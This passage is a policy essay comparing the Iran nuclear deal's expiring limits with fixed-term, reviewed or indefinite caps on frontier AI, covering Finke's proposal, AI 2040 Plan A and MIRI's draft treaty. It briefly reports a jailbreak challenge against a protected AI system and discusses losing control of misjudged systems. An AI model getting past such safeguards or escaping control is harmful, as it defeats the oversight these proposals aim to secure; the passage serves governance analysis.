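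Instead of expiry dates, Netanyahu proposed keeping the limits until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbors, its support for terrorism and its threats to annihilate Israel. He expected Iran to accept under pressure, because it needed a deal more than the United States did. Obama doubted that more pressure would bring a better deal. When Netanyahu also asked that Iran recognize Israel, Obama said this was like refusing to sign until the regime had completely transformed, and that the world needed limits precisely because it could not count on such a change. Goldberg thought that Iran "was not going to agree to a forever deal".

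Dubowitz posed a dilemma for the deal's defenders. If sanctions would be strong enough to enforce the deal ten years later, they were strong enough to win a better deal in 2015, when Iran's economy was fragile. If they were too weak to win a better deal, they would be too weak to enforce this one later. But governments that would punish Iran for breaking an agreement might not punish it for turning down a stricter one.

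### The attempt to extend the limits without Iran

In October 2017 Trump refused to certify the deal to Congress and called for US law to make all its limits permanent. Congress did not act. The following January, in *Statement on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) gave the European parties "a last chance" to reach a supplemental agreement with the US whose provisions would never expire. He said he would otherwise stop waiving US sanctions. The next waivers were due in May.

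Brian Hook, the State Department's policy planning chief, led the talks with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. By late March they had met in London, Paris and Berlin to discuss the expiry dates, long-range missiles and inspections. Hook acknowledged that Iran was in "technical compliance" with the deal. His instructions were to reach an agreement with the three European states, without Iran, Russia or China (Iran Watch's *Briefing on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Joint Commission* (2018)).

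The four governments could not change what Iran had promised, so the United States proposed that they commit in advance to restoring sanctions if Iran did certain things the 2015 deal allowed, such as expanding enrichment once the caps expired. Israel Hayom's *Fate of Iran deal may rest on late European interventions* (2018) reported that these automatic sanctions were the main sticking point.

Robert Einhorn, in *"Fix" the Iran deal, but don't move the goalposts*, agreed that the expiry dates were a flaw but predicted that this remedy would fail. He expected the Europeans to see it as a delayed threat to the deal. Iran would see it as changing the agreed terms, and its leaders would face strong domestic pressure to expand enrichment anyway and let Washington take the blame. He proposed using pressure and incentives to persuade Iran that it could fuel its reactors without a large enrichment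 program.

The Europeans nevertheless conceded a lot. According to an AP account in the Taipei Times (2018), they agreed in principle that Iran should never be less than a year from a bomb. At least one draft listed the 2015 caps in footnotes as limits that should continue. But the Europeans would not impose terms that Iran had not accepted. They looked instead for tools that could not expire, such as supervision of Iran's civilian nuclear needs.

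The two sides blamed each other for the failure. A senior Trump administration official said that the Europeans "could not agree to end the sunset clauses", while the Europeans felt that the Americans had walked out just short of an agreement (Axios' *Pompeo signaled Iran deal withdrawal to European colleagues* (2018)). Both accounts can be true, since the Europeans had accepted a permanent goal but had not agreed to enforce permanent limits against Iran's will.

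Probably no text would have satisfied Trump. The AP reported that he had already told aides he would not waive sanctions again, and that White House staff prepared for withdrawal while the talks continued. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo showed him the draft, Trump said it would not change his thinking. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which announced the withdrawal, Trump (2018) called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said that Iran could be on the verge of breakout even if it fully complied.

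Edelman and Wald (2018), in *Trump’s Quick Fix Approach to Iran Nuclear Deal Creates Untenable Policy Dilemma*, agreed with other critics that the United States had given up much of its leverage at the start, but advised staying in the deal for the time being while rebuilding pressure on Iran. Early concessions are in fact a reason to stay, because a government that has already made them gets the years of restraint in return only if the agreement continues.

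Because Trump would probably have rejected any text, the talks are weak evidence about whether governments can extend a deal's limits. They do show that extending limits is hard without the restrained state's consent, since the other parties can then only threaten to punish it for doing what the agreement permits. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had indicated that Iran would want something in return for its consent, saying that if the Americans wanted an addendum, "there has to be an addendum on everything".

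### What the events left untested

To win the argument, the critics needed to show that a large, legal Iranian nuclear program would lead to a bomb, or do serious harm even without one, and that other governments would be less able to respond in the 2030s than in 2015. They also needed a realistic alternative to the deal. The defenders needed to show that inspectors' warnings would still come in time once breakout took only weeks or a few months. They also needed the extra years to produce something, such as better intelligence, a less hostile Iran or a follow-on agreement.

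Most of this remains unknown. Trump withdrew before most of the deal's more contentious concessions took effect, according to a 2026 article in the Inquirer.

Later events have given the most support to the claim that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits. American sanctions after 2018 did not produce a longer deal, and Iran expanded its enrichment. In May 2026, after two rounds of attacks, Iran was still rejecting a permanent ban on enrichment, and Trump said that a 20-year suspension would be "enough" if the guarantees were real (Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). These events do not show that Iran would have refused 20 or 25 years of limits in 2015, when all six powers were pressing it together.

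Events only weakly tested the critics' claim that sanctions would be hard to restore. The United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and the Europeans triggered the return of UN sanctions in 2025. But the American sanctions returned little more than two years after relief began, so Iran never had the decade of foreign investment that Dubowitz had in mind.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the critics' reasoning would apply to a temporary limit on frontier AI. A data center that runs existing models can also train new ones, just as a centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so lawful growth while the limit was in force would shorten breakout time afterward. Penalties for violations would not deter a state that was waiting for the limit to expire. Governments that wanted to extend the limit would need the consent of the states bound by it.

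The comparison is weaker when it comes to measuring the danger. Weapons-grade uranium is a fixed target, and engineers can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would take to produce it. The Europeans could therefore discuss a permanent one-year minimum for that time in 2018, because inspectors could have checked it by counting centrifuges and measuring uranium stockpiles. A treaty could say that no state may come within a year of AGI, but inspectors would have no way to check. They could estimate how long a state would need to build a data center, but not how large a training run AGI would require, and governments might not agree on what counted as AGI.

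An AI agreement could also fail before its expiry date even if every party complied. A plant that keeps to 3.67% enrichment never produces weapons-grade uranium, but a developer that keeps to a cap on training compute could conceivably still reach AGI during the term through better algorithms.

Once the Iran deal's caps expired, Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked, but the NPT would still have forbidden it to build a bomb. AI has no such permanent treaty, so when a temporary cap ended, building AGI would become as lawful as preparing to build it. Defenders of the Iran deal replied to critics that it had no single sunset. Defenders of an AI treaty could say the same only if the treaty included lasting duties, such as permanent inspection of large data centers.

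Only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program under the deal, and five of the six powers it negotiated with already had nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the leading states would have to restrain themselves, and the governments best able to punish a breakout would also be the ones best able to attempt it. It would therefore be harder to assume, as Obama did, that someone would be able to respond when the limits ended.

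The case for buying time is stronger for AI than for uranium enrichment in one respect. Fifteen years of limits on AI might give researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems, so that the danger would be smaller when the limits ended, whereas enriched uranium would have been just as dangerous after fifteen years.

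## The case for a fixed term followed by a new decision

Supporters of a fixed term want governments to commit to restraint for a set number of years and then decide again using what they have learned. Under a five-year cap beginning in 2027, governments would have to agree only on what happens through 2031. They would not first have to agree on when AGI will arrive or what would make it safe to build.

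Everyone can tell when a fixed term has run out. Governments could argue for years about whether researchers had learned to control more capable systems, but they could hardly argue about whether January 1, 2032 had arrived. The dispute over the end of Resolution 2231 was about whether the old sanctions had returned first, not about whether the end date had arrived. Arms control negotiators also know how to write such clauses. The US-Soviet START treaty of 1991, which Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, had a 15-year term that the parties could extend by five years.

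Governments give up less when they sign for a limited time. A government that thinks AI might bring large gains, or expects its view of the risks to change quickly, can accept a five-year commitment more easily than an indefinite one.

A deadline also forces a review, which helps because any term may prove too short or too long. If they could agree, the governments meeting in 2032 could extend a five-year cap if researchers still lacked good methods of control, or lift it if those methods existed. They could also review a moratorium with no end date, but a government that liked the existing limits could keep postponing the discussion.

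### Why uncertain states choose finite terms

The best-known theoretical support for this view is *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. She argued that states limit an agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate it when they do not know how its gains will be divided. In her model, which Simmons and Steinberg (2007) excerpt in *International Law and International Relations*, two states know the total gain from an agreement but not how much each will receive.

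State A expects to receive *m* of the total gain *g*, and state B expects *g* − *m*. Once the agreement is running, A receives *m* + *e* and B receives *g* − *m* − *e*. The error *e* is random, but it stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts. If the total gain is 8 and each state expects 4, an error of 2 gives A 6 and B 2 in every period.

Neither state can observe *e* directly. Each sees only its overall results, such as its national income, which also fluctuate for unrelated reasons. Koremenos calls these fluctuations noise. A state whose economy grows in the first year cannot be sure whether the agreement or a good harvest caused the growth, but it learns more as the years pass.

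The states can sign one agreement for two periods or two agreements for one period each. Two agreements take more work to negotiate, but they let the states use the first period's results to estimate *e* and then adjust the terms so that each state again expects 4. Risk-averse states will accept the extra work because they prefer a certain 4 to an even chance of 2 or 6.

In the model, states prefer the shorter agreements when they are very unsure about the split, and the longer one when noise would prevent them from learning much. Koremenos illustrated both effects with simulated choices. When she raised the probability of each lopsided split from 30% to 50%, two short agreements became preferable to one long one. When she instead raised the probabilities of a good and a bad outside shock from zero to 20% each, the long agreement became preferable. In a version with more periods, greater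 noise also lengthens the first term, since the states need more time to learn.

Her main case is the NPT. As late as 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany refused to commit forever, because states without nuclear weapons could not tell how the treaty would affect their security or their civilian nuclear industries. Supporters of an indefinite treaty objected that a known end date would push states to obtain nuclear weapons by then. The negotiators compromised on 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty.

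The parties to the NPT reviewed it every five years and learned that it did not cut them off from civilian nuclear technology. By 1995 almost every state had joined, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The NPT is therefore an important counterexample to the fear that an expiry date must cause a rush to arm. But its clause allowed only for an extension, either indefinite or for one or more fixed periods, so a state could not count on the restraint ending in 1995.

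A finite term can also make a promise easier to keep. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to support prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. All of them could accept the quotas for a few years, and later agreements changed the shares. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. Koremenos thinks the United States, which joined to steady Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably have refused an indefinite agreement.

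Some broader evidence supports the theory. Koremenos tested its predictions on a random sample of 234 agreements and found that finite terms are more common where the consequences of cooperation are hard to foresee. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments reopen investment treaties after learning about their legal and political consequences. Both support the idea that states learn from agreements and act on what they learn. However, revising an investment treaty is much less dangerous than reopening a limit on a decisive technology.

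### Whether an unknown arrival date fits the theory

A cap on training compute would create the kind of uncertainty that Koremenos modeled. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Neither government could know whether the cap would preserve that lead or help China catch up by making algorithms matter more than chips. After five years they would have a much better idea, and could adjust the cap or the sharing of benefits. Both therefore have good reason to want a finite term, whatever they believe about AGI.

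Living under the agreement might reveal little about when AGI would arrive and the danger appear, because a cap that works prevents the event that would settle the question. Research under the cap could still give clues, for example if small models improved faster than anyone expected, but the parties could not infer the date from their results as they infer *e* in the model.

Koremenos's later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), is a closer fit. It treats a finite term as insurance against events that are beyond states' control and change what they gain from an agreement. A surprise in AI research could be such an event, and a finite term would let a government leave terms that had become unfavorable. Coffee exporters could wait for the next agreement to correct a bad quota, but a renegotiation might be useless if it came after someone had built a dangerous AGI.

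The 2001 model also assumes that states return to the position they started from if they fail to renew. After five years of AI restraint, they probably would not. Better algorithms and additional chips could make an open race in 2032 faster than the one they stopped in 2027, so failing to agree would have worse consequences at the end of the term than at the start.

Learning which side an agreement favors can also break it up. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models two parties that do not know which of them an agreement favors, find out gradually, and can leave at any time without penalty. A party that concludes the agreement favors the other has a reason to quit. Renegotiation helps only if the favored party can offer enough to keep the other in, and a state that expects to win an AI race may ask for more than the other parties can offer.

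### How Finke grades ways to end the limits

Finke uses four criteria to compare a fixed date with other relaxation conditions, which are tests for loosening or ending a cap. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies try to meet it only on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its assessment changes. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

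Finke ranks the criteria in that order of importance, except that sovereignty comes before verifiability. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect AI to bring large economic benefits. Such governments would care most about ending the limits at the right time, since they could lose a great deal by ending them too early or too late.

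| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
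| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own qualitative judgments. A fixed time limit gets its two high grades on the criteria that Finke considers least important, and a low grade on the most important one. The limit would expire on a set date regardless of progress in safety. Finke adds that developers who were confident the limits would lapse could spend the term preparing to expand, so the parties might have to restrict preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists could also time their campaigns to the end date.

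The alternatives to a fixed term also have problems. An absence of incidents among the weaker systems that people could still use would be weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately. A global project, in which the signatories develop advanced AI together, would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation. If the treaty required a particular state to join before the cap could end, that state could prolong the cap for everyone by refusing to join.

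Only progress in preparedness is graded high for accuracy. It covers both research on controlling AI and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects. But there is no agreed test for it. Governments could appoint a council of experts to assess it, but they might disagree with the council about which risks matter most or how much risk to accept.

Finke's example of a test against misuse shows how easily drafters could choose a bad test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had counted the first trial as proof of safety, it would have loosened its limits for a system with a serious weakness.

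### Five years, two years and four months

Finke proposes setting an end date now and deciding the conditions for relaxing the cap later. The cap would apply from the start, and the agreement would end after five years. During those years the signatories would set up an organization to propose the conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties had not settled the conditions in time, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end.

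The idea comes from the treaties on the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed themselves to research before they knew what limits they wanted, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. While the limits are in force, the signatories would work out the conditions for lifting them, after seeing how the cap affects safety research.

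The parties to the treaty, not the organization, would make the final decision. Finke expects some governments to worry more about AI than others, and wants to require them all to agree so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough.

Finke gives a calculation for only one of the three numbers, the four months' notice for withdrawal, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data center. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could catch up. Finke does not explain why the term should be five years instead of three or eight, or why the extension should be two. Five years leaves time to set up an organization and observe the effects of the cap. The ozone negotiators took two years, which suggests that a two-year extension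 could be useful, though they faced a simpler problem and had no deadline at which existing limits would expire.

Finke's proposal is therefore better than the low grade for a bare time limit suggests. The date would put pressure on governments to agree on conditions, and good conditions could supply the accuracy that the date lacks, but only if governments do agree on them.

### Plan A's timetable

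In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a more detailed plan for restraint with an intended end. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario showing what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 without government action.

The two countries reach their agreement in 2029 and briefly stop training new models. In the early 2030s they resume under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which they raise together while inspecting each other's data centers. Around 2035 they stop again, at the level of top human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They resume development toward superintelligence in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026)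 that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

*AI 2040 Plan A* plans for the agreement to end because its authors expect it to fail eventually. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's point that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years. If a halt on AI collapsed too, the race would begin again, and the authors think it "better for it to happen sooner under good conditions". This is their main reason for preferring their plan to a lasting halt.

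Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, adds other reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips, and the project estimates that a secret program using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training runs possible on much smaller computers, which are easier to hide. While governments waited, people would still face pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. Alexander concludes that the world should get what it wants from the agreement within a decade or two.

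These are good reasons not to rely on a halt lasting for generations, but they are weaker reasons for any particular date, because a government could accept them all and still think 2040 was too early. The plan seems to reflect this. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an August 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, says the halt can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, which makes 2040 a target. The plan calls the period after 2035 a pause, but it is closer to a moratorium, since development resumes only when the two governments are confident that it is safe.

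The plan also treats the length of a slowdown as a poor measure of its success. One of its authors argues that a five-year slowdown could reduce the danger much more than a ten-year one if developers used the time better. They would need to use capable AI systems to do a lot of safety research, and to study the kinds of systems that will eventually be dangerous. They would also have to accept less efficient designs when they are safer, for example by keeping a model's reasoning in readable language and using more chips to make up for the lost performance.

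The same author gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-managed years, 50% after ten years under a crude compute cap, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal estimates, but they show how strongly the author believes the claim. Managing the ten years well adds 45 percentage points over the crude cap, while the cap adds only 30 over no slowdown.

If this is right, Finke's five-year term could achieve little under a compute cap that prevented researchers from studying more capable systems. But if developers could build those systems during the term, they might misjudge one and lose control of it. A government that doubted its regulators could reasonably prefer the crude cap.

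### If five years pass without agreement

Suppose governments adopt Finke's proposal in January 2027. By December 2031 the new organization has proposed conditions, but one of the two leading states rejects them. It thinks it would win an open race and wants the agreement to end.

That state only has to refuse, because Finke makes the two-year extension depend on agreement. A party that blocks the conditions can also block the extension, and the cap then expires on schedule. The state does not have to give four months' notice or cite an extraordinary event. Letting a smaller group of signatories decide would stop a minor state from ending the cap this way, but any group that mattered would include both leaders.

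The other governments could try to win the state's consent by offering a higher ceiling or a larger share of the benefits. Koremenos has this kind of adjustment in mind, and it could work if the state objected to its share. It would probably fail if the state expected to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Even a successful bargain might last only until the extension ran out in December 2033.

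Drafters could reverse the renewal default, so that the cap continues until the parties accept conditions for relaxing it. Under Plan A, the ceiling likewise stays where it is unless both countries raise it. The NPT offers another model, in which a conference decides only how long to extend the treaty. Under any of these arrangements, a state determined to race would have to leave openly or break the agreement.

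With Finke's withdrawal clause, reversing the default would guarantee the other signatories only about four more months of restraint. It would also make the departing state explain itself, which could matter more. Finke assumes that no signatory can shut down another's data centers and that governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Withdrawing from a working treaty would probably damage a government's reputation more than letting the treaty expire.

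A defender of the five-year term can reply that the state might never have signed a cap that continues in a deadlock, and that five years of restraint are better than none. This is a serious argument, because one of the main attractions of a fixed term is that states accept it easily. But negotiators should at least ask for such a cap before settling for one that lapses. A government might refuse because it already plans to race in 2032, or only because it fears giving its rivals a veto, and in 2027 the others might be unable to tell which.

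## The case for restraint with no end date

A moratorium reverses the default in Finke's proposal, so a deadlock keeps the cap in place. Supporters favor this because whoever wants to resume development then has to persuade the others that it is safe.

Supporters of restraint with no end date argue that any end date would be arbitrary. A cap that lapses before people know how to build AGI safely only postpones the danger, and nobody can say when they will know. Forecasts of when AGI will become feasible don't help much either. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a written summary of his 2026 interview with Wiblin, gives Ord's 80% confidence interval as roughly three years to more than a hundred. Terms of five, fifteen and thirty years all fall inside that range.

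Keeping a moratorium too long is also easier to correct than letting a cap lapse too soon. Governments can lift a moratorium once they notice the mistake, but if a cap lapses too soon, someone may build a system that nobody can control, and it may then be too late for governments to correct the mistake.

Restraint that stays in force when a review meeting ends in deadlock is in effect a moratorium with scheduled reviews. Supporters of a fixed term who reply that five years is only the date of the next decision are therefore defending such a moratorium, if they also want the restraint to continue after a deadlock.

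### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, have drafted a treaty for a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers want to halt progress earlier, before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research.

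The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models.

Article XV begins, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same sentence. Under the Agreement, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and it must give twelve months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, and Finke proposes four months.

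During those twelve months, the departing state would have to give up its means of building advanced AI. It would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to places the agreement's Executive Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. A large cluster is anything with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the state later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its equipment.

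Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. Under them, a state that left the agreement would still be bound by its restraints. The coalition could probably enforce this against a small state, but enforcing it against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers.

The parties would hold a review conference every three years. Amendments would need consensus on the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a change. A technical body could adjust the training limits more easily, but the Council could veto its decisions.

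### Why the halt would be long, and what would end it

Scher and colleagues argue that alignment is probably a hard problem and that it will be difficult to know when someone has solved it. They accept that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", but it might not be enough. In their view, governments should therefore prepare for a long halt, which they could shorten if they later decided that less time was enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

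The paper suggests four conditions for lifting the restrictions, and leaves the details open:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment. But the articles on duration and revision do not include any of these conditions, so meeting all four would not end the halt unless the Executive Council agreed.

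A long halt also has to restrict research. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, inspectors would have to lower this limit to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to have the same assurance, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous.

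The draft therefore bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But it concedes that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. The longer the halt lasted, the more vulnerable it would become to a discovery made this way.

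### Ord's argument for a moratorium

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord objects to the word "pause" because it implies that people want to arrive at superintelligence, only a little later. He says it is not clear that they do. He proposes that governments agree not to go beyond some point, either until AI meets a standard or for the foreseeable future, and leave later generations free to change the decision. He compares this to a parent who rules out skydiving. A child might change the parent's mind with good evidence that it is safe, but the family does not start skydiving just because a certain amount of time has passed.

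His moratorium could start at a higher level of capability than MIRI's. He says he does not know where the line should be, and suggests limiting capabilities, yearly progress or how much AI companies use AI for their own research. He can imagine the United States and China allowing AGI but banning systems that far surpass human intelligence.

Ord doubts that anyone can yet write the full list of what companies would have to do before a moratorium ended. He would apply the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers, and points out that even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He also thinks that at least half the people on Earth should support superintelligence before anyone builds it.

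The interview covers several ways a moratorium could backfire. Wiblin raised them, and Ord agreed that they were possible:

- If a moratorium began too early, people might come to see it as a mistake and resist another one when the danger was real.
- Chip production could continue, so that AI advanced very quickly once the moratorium ended.
- Many companies could catch up to the limit and wait just below it, which would make the race afterward more competitive.

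The problems with chips and crowding arise when the limits end, so they apply at least as much to a fixed term, which has a known end date. The risk of a backlash applies more to a moratorium, because people might tolerate five years of restraint more easily than restraint with no end date.

Ord thinks a moratorium would probably become easier to keep over time. People would get used to it, and investors who had bet on unrestrained growth would write off their losses. Governments could stop chips from accumulating by telling ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, to stop producing those machines. He also points to the norms against using nuclear weapons and cloning humans, which have grown stronger with age. When the Korean War ended without anyone using a nuclear weapon, people began to see non-use as a rule they did not want to break. Similarly, hardly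 anyone wants to clone humans, even though scientists probably could.

These precedents are encouraging but imperfect. The nuclear taboo applies to using nuclear weapons, and several states built them while the taboo was growing stronger. Human cloning offers a government little military or economic advantage, whereas advanced AI could offer much of both. Ord himself says only that it is uncertain how a moratorium would develop.

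### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public support and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". Its early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and it had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Ord signed it, and Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to put it into practice.

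Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the proposal as a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely". The proposal's actual wording is stricter. It makes safety and public support the minimum conditions for lifting the ban, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met. It also requires a scientific consensus on safety, which might form long after the technology was safe, or mistakenly before it was.

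The statement does not define consensus or buy-in, or specify who would judge them. That made it easier for people with very different politics to sign, but treaty negotiators would have to settle those questions and decide how far short of superintelligence the ban should begin. Ord sees the statement as a way to start that discussion by first agreeing on an outcome that nobody wants.

### A test that nobody can meet

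A moratorium is a permanent ban in practice if nobody can ever meet the conditions for lifting it. MIRI's conditions are open to this objection. Scher and colleagues want alignment researchers to build a record of success, but they also expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which the halt would forbid. Success with the permitted systems would therefore be weak evidence about the forbidden ones. A globally monitored project could gather better evidence by advancing slowly, but governments would have to let it begin before they had that evidence. Finke's most accurate condition, progress in preparedness, has the same problem.

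The voting rules could make the test even harder to meet, because a single state that benefits from the halt could veto ending it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead lets a council of 15 states change the training limits by majority vote. No single state could block a change, but the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty in which others could outvote them.

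Some supporters would accept the conclusion and say that nobody should build superintelligence unless someone can show it is safe. But a moratorium also appeals to people who want advanced AI eventually. In *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that a halt of years or decades could be very valuable, but only if people eventually lift it. A permanent halt would deprive humanity of most of its potential. And if the rest of science kept advancing, AGI would become easier to build, so governments would need ever harsher controls to prevent it.

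### Giving up an option of unknown worth

A government may be reluctant to give up AGI indefinitely when it does not know what AGI would be worth. Italy and West Germany had a similar concern in 1967, when they refused to join a nuclear treaty that had no end date. MIRI's draft makes the problem worse, because a state that changed its mind would have to surrender its chips to leave.

Supporters reply that the option to build superintelligence may be worth nothing. If superintelligence would kill the people of the state that built it along with everyone else, a government loses nothing by promising not to build it. Ord expects leaders to see this more clearly as AI advances. He compares it to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when he followed the case numbers closely but saw the danger only about two weeks before everyone else.

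This reply works for a government that is nearly certain of disaster. A government that sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of great wealth and power might still want to keep the option. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, but acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one.

States sometimes accept obligations with no end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, but they already knew the value of the weapon they were giving up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be a better model, since its members agreed to make it indefinite only after 25 years of experience with it. MIRI's researchers sketch a gradual path in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods before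 they accept binding limits. A fixed term could be one step toward a moratorium.

### The benefits people would forgo

MIRI's researchers admit that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. To reduce the loss, the draft encourages specialized systems for uses such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modeling. The benefits lost would then be limited to those that more capable general systems could add.

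A moratorium with no end date could still mean giving up a lot. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be powerful enough to end humanity should also expect it to be very useful if someone could control it. The moratorium also sets no limit on the wait for those benefits, which matters most to people who are already old or ill.

### Plan S and the risk of a later collapse

The AI Futures Project uses the name Plan S for a complete halt. It prefers its own Plan A, in which AI keeps advancing under joint supervision. Its main reason is that a halt might collapse later, in worse conditions.

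The START treaties, the project's example, had end dates, so their ending is weak evidence against agreements without one. New START, for instance, had a ten-year term and one five-year extension, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better example because it had no end date, yet the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it.

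MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement might not last long enough. They can imagine leaders having to choose between the risk that a secret project would succeed and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S is better if the agreement is likely to be stable and more capable AI would either help little with safety research or be too dangerous to build, and Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and more capable AI would be safe and useful for that research. It thinks that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It is not confident that Plan A would last either. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes the project's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040.

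One of the plan's authors prefers Plan A because, if either plan collapsed after three years, increasingly capable systems would have done a lot of useful alignment research under Plan A, while Plan S would have gained time but produced much less research. The author still sees an important advantage in a halt, because it is simpler and harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep judging how far they can safely raise the ceiling, and one bad judgment could be catastrophic. If collapse were very unlikely, the author would rate the two plans about equally and might prefer Plan S, but would still want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of secret projects and other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

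The project's preferred version of Plan S is milder than MIRI's proposal. It halts progress for at least three to five years and then resumes it slowly, with the aim of eventually reaching superintelligence. MIRI's draft contains no such commitment.

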